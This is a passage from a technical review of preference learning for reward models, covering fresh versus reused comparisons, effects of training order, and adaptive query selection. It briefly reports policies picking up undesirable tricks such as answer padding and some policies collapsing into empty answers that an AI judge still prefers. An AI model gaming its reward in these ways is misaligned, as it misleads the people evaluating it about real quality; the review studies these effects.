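When two answers are sampled from the policy, the chance that exactly one is padded is 50% if half of all answers are padded, 18% if nine in ten are, and 2% if 99 in 100 are. Pairs in which both answers are padded don't show whether people dislike padding. The flaw is therefore easy to correct while it is spreading and hard to correct once nearly every answer has it. Adding a few answers from an older policy would bring back pairs in which only one answer is padded.

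Frequent labelling reduces this problem. Ibarz and colleagues write that labellers can penalise an undesirable trick as soon as it becomes a significant part of the agent's behaviour. Their human labellers labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between sessions. Whether this is frequent enough depends on how quickly a trick becomes common in the agent's behaviour.

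### What the policy has not yet reached

Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a robot called Bob that is trying to pick up blocks. The questioner selects a query about something else, and the human overseer advises Bob not to harm people, which doesn't help with the blocks. The question is wasted if the goal is to learn to grasp, but a developer would want the reward model to penalise harm before the robot gets near a person. If every question is about recent behaviour, people can only condemn a dangerous action after the policy has taken it. This is harmless in a simulator but could be unacceptable with a real robot.

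A policy may also never reach the behaviour worth asking about. In the Atari study, agents trained from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Points are rare in these games, so most clips from a beginner contain none, and comparing them provides little information. Recordings of an expert player helped, partly because the agent could imitate them.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried two ways of using the recordings in comparisons. Asking for labels on pairs of expert clips, to cover more of the game, did not change performance. Pairing expert clips with clips from the agent's early play, and automatically preferring the expert, improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero but lowered them on Breakout, where the expert had played badly. The automatic pairs added 1,000 labels to the largest schedule, which may account for some of the gain. Still,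 the results suggest that behaviour the policy cannot yet produce is most useful when people can compare it with the policy's current behaviour.

The main reply to this objection is that the agent should do the exploring. Hu and colleagues argue that the agent should try new things and the questions should follow it, rather than range over old behaviour. Their agent's learning algorithm rewards it for varying its actions, and QPA performed worse without that reward. *SENIOR* (2025) builds on this by giving the agent extra reward for states that it has rarely visited and that people seem to prefer, so that later queries include more behaviour relevant to the task. This answers the problem in Montezuma's Revenge better than the problem with Bob, because the agent must still try something before anyone judges it.

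### Fresh comparisons for language models

Chatbot developers can obtain new pairs whenever they like by sampling two answers from the current policy, but human labels for them are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reuse the old labels and change how much each one counts. They multiply the loss on a pair of answers, A and B, by

w = π_now(A) · π_now(B) / (π_start(A) · π_start(B))

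where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to an answer. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much. The reward model then trains as if the comparisons had come from the current policy. Retraining after every policy update would be too expensive, so the team does it at intervals.

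On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this method produced better policies than standard RLHF or DPO. It uses no new answers or labels, so its gains must come from fitting the reward model to the answers most relevant to the current policy. Some of the benefit of following the policy is therefore available without collecting new preferences.

The method becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the loss. The team's error bound includes a term proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W grows tenfold, N must grow a hundredfold to keep that term the same. Reweighting also can't provide information about kinds of answer that are missing from the data.

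*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that repeatedly adapts a reward model trained on older preference data to the latest policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The policy learned faster than with an unchanged reward model and scored better on the true reward, including on a separate test set.

The strongest theoretical case for new comparisons concerns DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that samples every pair from the starting policy with one that samples each batch from its current policy. How much their results differ depends on coverage, a number C that is higher when a policy's answers show less of the variation that matters for the ideal policy. If mentions of a new deadline vary ten times as much among the ideal policy's answers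 as among the starting policy's, C is at least 10 for the starting policy.

In the worst case, the learner with fixed data needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to reduce the error to ε. The learner that keeps sampling from its current policy needs only about C · ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 10,000 and 4.6, though the formulas leave out constants. Sampling from the current policy helps because each batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch of answers shows more of the relevant variation and is more informative.

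This works only if each batch is large enough to move the policy in the right direction. The proof also assumes a simple class of policies that includes the ideal one, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. On practical tasks, Kim and colleagues found that DPO with new pairs beat DPO with old ones and improved steadily from round to round. They also warn that repeated training on the same AI judge can lead to overfitting.

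Another of their results counts against this view. They designed a way of choosing pairs before training that covers all the relevant differences between answers, and proved that DPO then converges in two rounds, however poor the starting policy's coverage is. A learner needs comparisons that cover the right differences. Sampling from the current policy is a convenient way to get such comparisons, but a good enough plan made in advance could replace most of that sampling.

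Some rewards may not need refreshing as the policy improves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes an AI judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers used it to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The judge's probabilities stayed close to the policy's true accuracy as its answers changed, and the average reward the judge gave never exceeded that accuracy. But this judge scores correctness, and the standard for a correct answer stays the same as the policy changes. Preferences are harder to model, because people may care about different things once every answer is competent.

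## Whether the first or the last examples leave the larger mark

A team that keeps collecting preferences about its current policy and trains on them as they arrive always trains on the newest comparisons last. According to the lock-in view, the oldest comparisons still have the most influence. Research on catastrophic forgetting instead predicts a recency effect, in which the last examples count most because networks that train on new data tend to lose what earlier data taught them. Both can happen in the same network, because early data can make later data harder to learn even after the network has forgotten the early data. The experiments in this section trained image classifiers, language models and DPO policies, but no separate reward models.

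### How the learning rate weights each position

A very simple learner shows why neither answer holds in general. It estimates an average from a stream of numbers, and after each number x it moves its estimate m by a fraction η of the difference, where η is the learning rate:

m ← m + η(x − m)

Every later update shrinks the influence of the earlier numbers. If there are n numbers, the share of number k in the final estimate is

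η_k × (1 − η_(k+1)) × … × (1 − η_n)

The table gives this share for three positions in a stream of 100 numbers.

| Learning rate | 1st number | 69th number | 100th number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 | 0.0003% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 1/k at step k | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Falling in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.001 | 0.06% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

With a constant rate, the last numbers count much more than the earlier ones, and with a rate of 1/k, all positions count equally. With the straight-line decay, the 69th number counts most, because the steps are small by the time later numbers arrive.

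Deep networks are much more complicated, but experiments on language models show a similar pattern. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured how well finished models with 610 million parameters predicted the text from each point in their training. High-quality data helped most when placed at the point where these predictions were best, which was not simply the end of training, when the learning rate was lowest.

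In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the team raised the share of carefully selected text during the last tenth of training. This gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. With a cosine schedule, which had already reduced the rate by then, the score was slightly lower than without the extra text. The team suspects that the rate was too low for the model to adapt. As a remedy, *Puro-2B* (2026) describes continuing at a constant rate after the usual decay and averaging the last several checkpoints.

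### When early data get in the way

The strongest recent evidence for lock-in comes from Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They compare a network that starts on the target data with one that starts on something else, then give both the same long second phase of training. For a network with N parameters, they define primacy sensitivity as

Δ(N) = final error after starting on other data − final error after starting on target data

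A positive value means that the early exposure to other data did lasting harm.

In the vision experiments, the other data were pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second lasted 120,000. In the second phase, three quarters of the updates used correct labels and the rest used a new set of random ones. Narrow networks that had started on random labels ended up much less accurate on the real task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and almost disappeared in the widest.

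By the end, the narrow networks had largely forgotten the early random labels, but the harm remained. Harwani and Zheng also compared the most active neurons at the end of each phase. The overlap was greatest in narrow networks, and both the overlap and the harm generally fell as width increased. They infer that a wide network can learn the real task with other neurons, while a narrow one must reuse neurons that the random labels have already shaped.

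The team then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model spent the first half of training on either English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three quarters English for every model. At all three sizes, the models that started on something other than English finished with a higher loss on new English text.

Harwani and Zheng attribute the contrast with the vision results to capacity. The image datasets stayed the same size while the networks grew, whereas the larger language models trained on more text, which kept their capacity scarce. Their training settings only partly support this explanation. The largest model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest but only 4.8 times as much text, so text per parameter fell from 2.9 bytes to 1.4.

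A more serious problem is that the two groups of language models saw different amounts of English, which made up 87.5% of the updates for models that started on English and 37.5% for the others. The gap therefore reflects both the order and more than twice as much training on English. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge, which would make the amount of English less important, but the comparison still doesn't hold the examples fixed. The vision experiments have a milder version of this problem, because one group got a third more updates on correct labels than the other.

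Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes in later data early. At each step, a batch from a fixed tenth of the English data has a 30% chance of replacing the ordinary batch, so the number of updates doesn't change. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered the loss on English in every condition, and also the loss on an even mix of English and the alternative. But it also raised the share of English updates from 37.5% to about 56%, which is closer to the even mix in the test, so some of the benefit may come from better balance rather than early timing.

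The team also reversed the order, with English first. When the second half contained no English, early exposure made little difference to the later learning of code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish. These tests, which used the smallest model, suggest that early data do more harm when the later data have less in common with them.

### The same examples in both orders

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, fine-tuned language models on questions and answers generated from 88 neuroscience papers. In each test, they trained the models on two types of question in consecutive blocks and changed only the order of the blocks, keeping the examples, number of updates and random seeds the same. They then measured accuracy on a third type of question that was not in the training data.

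Definitions help a model learn to answer questions that combine two pieces of evidence, while critiques of research methods make it worse at them. This pair gave the clearest result, and the table shows how many percentage points the models gained on those questions when the definitions came last.

| Model | Compared with definitions first | Compared with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.2 | 4.7 |
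| Qwen3 4B | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, constant learning rate | 15.1 | 12.2 |

With the usual decaying learning rate, the 4B model gained 9.55 points when the examples were shuffled and 7.75 when the definitions came first, a difference of only 1.8 points. The critiques apparently caused most of their harm even when mixed in with the definitions, and a final block of definitions reversed much of it. The effect grew when the learning rate stayed constant, as the averaging example suggests.

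Before these runs, Siboni and Rostami had measured how much each type of question helps or harms each of the others, and had recorded a prediction that the effect of order would be half the difference between the two sources. For definitions and critiques in the 4B model, they predicted 8.3 points, which was close to the result. The prediction failed for the other four source pairs. Three showed no clear effect, and in the fourth, putting the more helpful source last lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

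Three further pairs were meant as controls, but two of them had large differences between their sources. In one of these two, order had almost no effect, and in the other, putting the better source last lowered the score by 4.1 points. The last examples therefore do not always have the larger effect, even in short fine-tuning runs with one pass through the data. Each order had only three runs. A program marked an answer correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer, so the last block may have changed the form of the answers as well as their content.

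Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with preference data in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on one objective and then another, in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs of answers on which the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change. The table covers two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and verbosity with coherence.

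| Objective | Trained first, measured immediately | Trained first, measured at the end | Trained second, measured at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |

Three of the four objectives finished 2 to 4 points higher when they came second, and harmlessness finished 1.7 points higher when it came first. These small differences are the net result of two larger effects. Every objective lost 5 to 11 points to forgetting while the policy trained on the other one. But every objective also reached a lower accuracy when trained second than it had immediately after being trained first, as lock-in predicts. Part of that shortfall arose because the second stage had to recover accuracy lost during the first. Training on harmlessness first, for example, pushed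 helpfulness down to 38%.

The strength of the training signal also mattered. In another dataset, where harmlessness was much easier to learn, harmlessness accuracy stayed at 96% while the policy trained on helpfulness. Helpfulness reached 67% when it was trained first but only 59% when it was trained after harmlessness. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the updates for the second objective were nearly at right angles to those for the first. The two objectives therefore seldom pushed the weights in opposite directions, and the forgetting probably came from indirect drift.

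### Traces of order in a trained network

Training order can leave a trace inside a network that doesn't show up in its accuracy. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the model's internal activations whether an alias came from the first group or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on aliases it had not been trained on.

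The trace of training order mainly reflects recency. When the model trained on an earlier group again, that group's activations moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. But 30 further passes through all six groups, shuffled together, did not erase the trace of the original order, and the probe was still right about 63% of the time. When the data were shuffled from the start, the probe did no better than chance. A team that trains on weekly batches in sequence and then on all of them shuffled together may therefore end up with a different network from a team that retrains the original weights on the shuffled pool.

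The trace also appeared after a single pass through a larger set of examples, and when Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Its practical importance is unclear. They trained the model to report with 80% accuracy which of two stages an alias came from, but they did not show that the model uses this information otherwise.

Even ordinary shuffling can leave detectable differences between models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained billion-parameter language models on the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models had nearly identical benchmark scores, but a classifier could tell which of three had written a passage 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models that differed only in data order were also distinguishable, and changing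 the order had a larger effect on how often they used particular words than changing the starting weights did. Similarly, two reward models trained on different shuffles could be equally accurate but favour different wording.

### Repeating the same order

The effect of swapping two batches, A and B, can be approximated from the slope and curvature of the loss. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, and let H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the weights move. The difference between the final weights after "A then B" and after "B then A" is roughly

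η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

With two batches, halving the learning rate reduces the effect of order to about a quarter. This is why the lower learning rate shrank the gap between the two orders so sharply in the earlier politeness example.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that these small differences can carry information. If the order is reshuffled on every pass, they point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their sum after n steps grows only like √n. If the same order repeats, they can add up in proportion to n. Over 10,000 steps, the sum would be about 100 times the effect of one step with reshuffling, and up to 10,000 times with a repeated order.

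LeDoux trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training data covered 0.3% of the possible pairs.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Reshuffled on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| One random order, repeated | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, repeated | 99.5% after 487 passes |
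| Sorted by the correct answer, repeated | 0.01%, which is chance, after 5,000 passes |

The order also shaped the network's solution. When the data was sorted by remainder after division by 99, the network represented numbers mainly through a wave that repeats 101 times (about 9,973 divided by 99) over the full range, a pattern that no single example contained.

The reshuffled result comes from one random seed, though most of the other seeds that LeDoux tried with the two successful orders also worked. More importantly, the advantage of a fixed order depends on data being scarce. In a smaller version of the task, with about a quarter of all possible pairs in the training data, reshuffling also worked, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster. A reward model that makes one pass through its comparisons can't benefit from a repeated order.

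Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, use a similar approximation to predict the result of an order without training on it. They train a model once, calculate the update that every batch would have produced at every point in that run, and correct for the different weights a new order would have reached. With 256 batches, this takes about 65,000 (256²) update calculations, after which assessing each new order takes little compute.

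On a model with 636 million parameters, the simpler version of the method misjudged the final perplexity by an average of 0.021 with 256 batches, compared with 0.047 for a random guess within the range of actual results. In a separate test with eight large batches, the model retained the later ones better. Batches that resembled the test text also helped more when they came late, while the position of dissimilar batches had little or no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary language modelling, but the method could in principle help screen orders for a reward model.

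### What may carry over to reward models

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with billions of parameters and learns from far less data than was used in pretraining. It should therefore have spare capacity, which makes the crowding in Harwani and Zheng's narrow networks less likely. Gradient starvation can still occur, because it isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

Short fine-tuning, usually with a single pass, makes it more plausible that the last examples leave the larger mark, especially if the learning rate stays high until late. In the earlier length example, 80 early comparisons favour longer answers and 20 late ones favour shorter answers. The best-fitting weight on length is +0.62 in any order. With one pass and a step size of 0.1, the average final weight is about +0.15 if the 20 comparisons favouring shorter answers come last and +0.83 if they come first.

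The stronger influence of the late comparisons is useful here because they cover the kind of answer the policy now writes. It would be harmful if the last batch came from careless labellers or covered only one topic. Order matters this much because the two batches push the same weight in opposite directions. If the model had separate weights for short and long answers, the late comparisons would not overwrite the early ones.

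Recently learned material can also be the easiest to lose. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on general web text, then on music texts, then on chemistry texts. In one experiment, they fixed the total amount of music data. Models that saw all of it in the second stage were best at music immediately after that stage, but models that had seen some of it earlier, mixed into the web text, retained more after the chemistry stage.

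A team can't mix in comparisons it hasn't collected yet, but it can keep using old ones. Feng and colleagues found that replaying earlier data during the second stage also helped the models retain what they had learned. If a reward model trains on a new batch every week, testing it immediately after each batch could therefore overstate how well it will retain what it learned from that batch.

### The missing experiment

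The length test proposed earlier trains one reward model first on pairs won by longer answers and another first on pairs won by shorter ones. It could be part of a larger experiment on comparisons with known collection dates. All runs would start from the same weights. Some would train on the comparisons in the order they were collected, others in reverse, and several in independently shuffled orders as a baseline.

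With three runs per order, Siboni and Rostami could reliably detect effects of about 2 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about a dozen runs per order, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The team would also have to repeat the main orders with constant and decaying learning rates, and with one and several passes over the data, because these settings can change which comparisons count most.

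The test pairs should include both early and late kinds of answer, because overall accuracy would not be enough to judge the results. Probes could measure how clearly each reward model represents features such as length and politeness, and changing one feature at a time would show whether it affects the score. If early comparisons have the more lasting effect, the features they favour should keep a larger influence on the scores, even after later comparisons contradict them. If recent comparisons have the larger effect, the scores should best match the comparisons used near the end of training. Further training on the whole set, shuffled, would then show how much of the difference a team can remove without retraining from the original weights.

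## Whether choosing questions adaptively beats asking at random

A team that hasn't yet paid for its labels can choose which comparisons to collect as well as the order in which to train on them. Suppose it has 20,000 unlabelled pairs of answers and money for 1,000 judgements. It can pick pairs at random, or it can select them adaptively by scoring every pair with the current reward model, asking about the highest-scoring pairs, retraining the model and repeating the process. In studies that fixed the network's features, adaptive selection produced more accurate reward models than random selection. Its effect on policies is much less consistent.

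### Scoring a possible question

One common rule, ensemble disagreement, trains several reward models on the same data from different random starting weights. If model m gives answer A a probability P_m of winning, and P̄ is the average over all M models, the pair's score is the variance

(1/M) × Σ (P_m − P̄)²

Bıyık and colleagues compare two rules for a learner that keeps a probability for every candidate reward function. Volume removal applies Bayes' rule but leaves out the rescaling that makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one. The total therefore shrinks, and the rule picks the query with the largest expected shrinkage:

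1 − P̄(A)² − P̄(B)²

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward, in bits:

H(P̄) − average of H(P) over the candidates

Here H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(P̄) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The average of H(P) is the uncertainty that would remain given the person's reward function, so it is high when the person finds the choice difficult. The best question has an answer the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

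Suppose a learner gives equal probability to two, four, six and eight sentences as the length people want for an email to a professor, and assumes that each sentence above or below the ideal lowers the reward by one point. The table shows scores for three possible questions, with the four candidate lengths treated as an ensemble of four models.

| Lengths of the two replies | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
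|---|---|---|---|
| Two and eight sentences | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| Two and four sentences | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.37 bits |
| Both two sentences | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

When a two-sentence reply is compared with an eight-sentence one, the four candidates give the shorter reply a 99.8%, 88%, 12% and 0.2% chance of winning. These average 50%, so H(P̄) is 1 bit. The four separate values of H average 0.28, which leaves a gain of 0.72 bits. For two sentences against four, the gain is 0.89 − 0.53, or about 0.37 bits, so the learner selects the first comparison.

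The last row shows a flaw in volume removal. Both answers are equally likely under every candidate, so the learner can't learn anything from the question, yet it gets the maximum score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that any query with identical options gets this score. A similar rule could lead a self-driving car to ask whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their user studies, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, and in four simulated tasks the learner needed fewer of them. Both rules are adaptive, though, so these results don't show that either beats random questions.

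### From broad contrasts to close calls

If the two-sentence reply beats the eight-sentence one, there is a 94% probability that the ideal length is two or four sentences. Repeating the question would then yield 0.22 bits, while comparing two sentences with four would yield 0.47. The learner therefore moves from a comparison that divides all its candidate lengths to a finer one near the best reply it knows of. If the eight-sentence reply wins instead, the learner next compares six sentences with eight. The resulting order resembles an easy-to-hard curriculum, though nobody has rated the pairs for difficulty.

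These rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best adaptive sequence is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on large problems. A greedy choice can waste questions. Suppose half of all users care about neither apologies nor new deadlines, 20% care only about apologies, 20% only about deadlines and 10% about both. Users answer without error, and say "equal" if they have no preference. The team can ask each user two questions.

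Comparing a reply that has both features with one that has neither splits the users evenly and yields 1 bit of information. A question about apologies alone yields 0.88 bits, so the greedy rule starts with the combined question. If the user prefers the reply with both features, the team then asks about apologies. If the user wants an apology, the team has no questions left to find out whether they also want a deadline. This leaves the preferences of 30% of users uncertain. Asking about apologies and then about deadlines would have identified every user's preferences. With no limit on questions, however, the greedy start would need only 1.8 questions per user on average, so whether it is a mistake depends on the budget.

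When queries are chosen greedily by volume removal, the total volume removed is guaranteed to be reasonably close to that of the best sequence. The guarantee covers only volume removed, which a query with identical options also maximises. Information gain has no such guarantee.

### Designing a whole batch

Labellers usually work in batches, and the 50 highest-scoring pairs may all ask about the same thing. Experimental design, an older branch of statistics, scores the batch as a whole. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model. For a Bradley-Terry model, the information in a batch is the matrix

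F = Σ P(1 − P) · x xᵀ

where x is again the difference in features. A D-optimal design picks the batch with the largest determinant of F, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

Four questions, each with P = 0.5 and a difference of one unit in a single feature, give a determinant of 0 if all four are about politeness, because the weight for deadlines remains unknown. The determinant is 0.19 with three about politeness and one about deadlines, and 0.25 with two about each. The rule therefore favours pairs that have uncertain answers and together cover different features. If the learner's belief is roughly bell-shaped, a version that also counts past comparisons comes close to maximising information gain.

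Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a reward model doesn't need precise weights where the winner is already clear. If the estimated gap between two answers is 3 points, give or take 2, the first answer is almost certainly better. A gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, could go either way. Their greedy rule scores each pair by

margin of error − |estimated gap|

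which gives −1 for the clear pair and 0.3 for the close one. A rule that looks only at the margin of error would ask about the clear pair.

They also calculate how many labels this can save. Suppose there are d separate features to learn, all with a weight of 1 except one with a small weight ε. A rule that reduces the largest margin of error needs labels roughly in proportion to d/ε², because it continues to query every feature until the hardest one has been learned. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

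### Demonstrations before questions

Bıyık and colleagues give a short proof that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives, so the order can only change how much the answers add. The answers add at least as much if the robot chooses its questions after seeing the demonstrations, because it can still ask the questions it would have asked without them, or pick better ones.

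The proof assumes that

- the reward is a weighted sum of known features,
- people give a demonstration with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they demonstrate what they want,
- each demonstration depends only on the person's reward function, and not on earlier demonstrations or questions,
- and the robot chooses its questions by information gain.

The third assumption is doubtful, since someone who has just compared 15 attempts at a task may demonstrate it better. The proof is sound for a single question, but for several it requires the best sequence of questions, which the greedy method may not find. A demonstration could leave the robot with the beliefs in the apology example, where the greedy method chooses a poor first question.

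In simulations of four tasks, with one perfect demonstration and 15 questions, the robot's estimates were consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came first. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than when it came, especially after few questions. The team used only one demonstration because more would have made the effect of timing even smaller. In a separate test with a robot arm, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one. Good demonstrations were harder to produce for that task, and several poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights.

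### Results with simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose their queries, but found that in some tasks it performed worse than random selection. *PEBBLE* reported that it performed better than random selection for a four-legged robot learning to walk.

Lee and colleagues compared more rules on that robot in *B-Pref*, with ten runs each. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat uniform random sampling, and so did choosing the pairs for which a single reward model's prediction was closest to 50%. A rule that spread its questions over as many different kinds of clip as possible did no better than random sampling and took longer to compute.

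In one test, the simulated teacher could call two clips equally good. The uncertainty-based rules produced more ties than the other rules, yet led to better policies. A tie is evidence against any candidate reward function that predicted a clear winner, so it is uninformative only if every candidate predicted it.

Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on only one robot, and they conclude that the effects of such design choices vary by task. Their comparison therefore doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues, who found that adaptive selection did worse than random selection on some other tasks. One possible reason is query-policy misalignment, in which reward models disagree most about behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

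### Reward models for language

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. They used one of three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to turn each answer into a fixed numerical representation, and trained a small reward model on these representations. A gold reward model supplied the labels. In each round, the method selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000.

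The two D-optimal variants ranked new answers most accurately and gave the most stable results. They were also best at picking a good answer out of 500. Both variants improved further with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, which would be expected if later questions benefit from earlier answers. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They froze a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained only a last layer on its features, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule gave higher accuracy on new pairs than random selection and four other adaptive rules. D-optimal design did well early but improved little near the end, while asking about the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. This matches the email example, where broad questions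 were most useful at first and near-ties later.

However, asking only about the closest calls can work poorly. In a test with artificial data, Zhao and Jun mixed 60 easy comparisons that varied in many ways with 40 hard ones that all depended on the same distinction. Always choosing the closest call concentrated the questions on that distinction, and this method did much worse than every other, including random selection.

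Neither paper trained a policy against its reward models, but Zhao and Jun used theirs to pick one of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured their rule over all the others, but some confidence intervals included zero.

### Policies trained with DPO

In *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), policies trained on adaptively chosen pairs of answers earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs, both on summaries and on long answers to questions. The method describes each pair by how training on it would change the policy's weights, and picks pairs whose effects differ most from those of pairs already labelled. In each round, the current policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and the method chose 50. A reward model fitted to human choices both labelled the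 pairs and scored the final policies, so the gains show that the policies learned that model's preferences faster, not necessarily people's.

The size of the weight changes also depends on answer length, so without a correction the method selects pairs partly by length. Correcting for this improved results on long answers but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing questions adaptively rather than at random. They used DPO with new pairs from the current policy. Their adaptive rule first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several AI judges and three runs per setting.

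Adaptive selection had the higher average win rate in only 10 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. When GPT-5 or one of its smaller versions was the judge, random selection did better in all six combinations. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with adaptive selection and 9 seconds without it. Adaptive selection did not reliably reduce the hours of expert labelling needed, though a large reduction would have outweighed the slower cycle.

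The possible advantage of choosing questions adaptively was in preventing collapse, as some policies scored well with the judge while losing general ability. One version of Gemma 2B ended up giving empty answers to all 16 test prompts, although the judge preferred its answers to the starting model's more than 70% of the time. The table shows settings with large differences. Ability is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

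| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, adaptive | Ability, random | Ability, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 97% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 53% | −10.4 | −0.7 |
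| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Oh and colleagues emphasise the results for Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where adaptive selection avoided the collapses. Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern in two settings and the reverse in a third. With the Skywork judge on general instructions, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 1.7B lost over 9 points on average under both methods. Each setting had only three runs, so one collapse is enough to produce such an average. The evidence that adaptive selection prevents collapse is therefore weak.

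### Why the studies disagree

The adaptive rules differ, which may explain much of the conflict. Oh and colleagues select pairs with a large reward gap. Information gain and D-optimal design give such pairs little weight because the answer is nearly certain if the model is right, so asking about them is useful mainly when the model is confidently wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar rule, with mixed results. It did well with Gemma 2B, but with Llama 2 7B it started well and then fell behind random selection in later rounds. They explain that by then the model was usually right about the pairs with large gaps, so labels for those pairs taught it little. Shen and colleagues also tested a rule that seeks large gaps, and D-optimal design beat it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one adaptive rule, so their results don't rule out gains from others.

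They attribute random selection's strong performance to the pool of pairs. Pairs newly generated by the current policy already concern relevant behaviour, so a random sample is informative and varied with almost no effort. In a fixed pool, many pairs may be redundant or out of date, so a selection rule can help more by avoiding them. But Lin and colleagues also used new pairs from the current policy and still found an advantage for adaptive selection, so the pool can't be the whole explanation.

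The number of labels may matter too. Lin and colleagues collected 50 labels per round, while Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps of 64 pairs each, which implies thousands of labels even if they reused each pair for several updates. A random sample that large will probably include most of the useful kinds of comparison anyway.

The studies also use different measures of success. A selection rule can raise accuracy on close pairs without changing which answers a policy learns to write, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy. Both studies of reward models kept the features fixed, which suits the theory behind their selection rules, but in DPO the features change during training.

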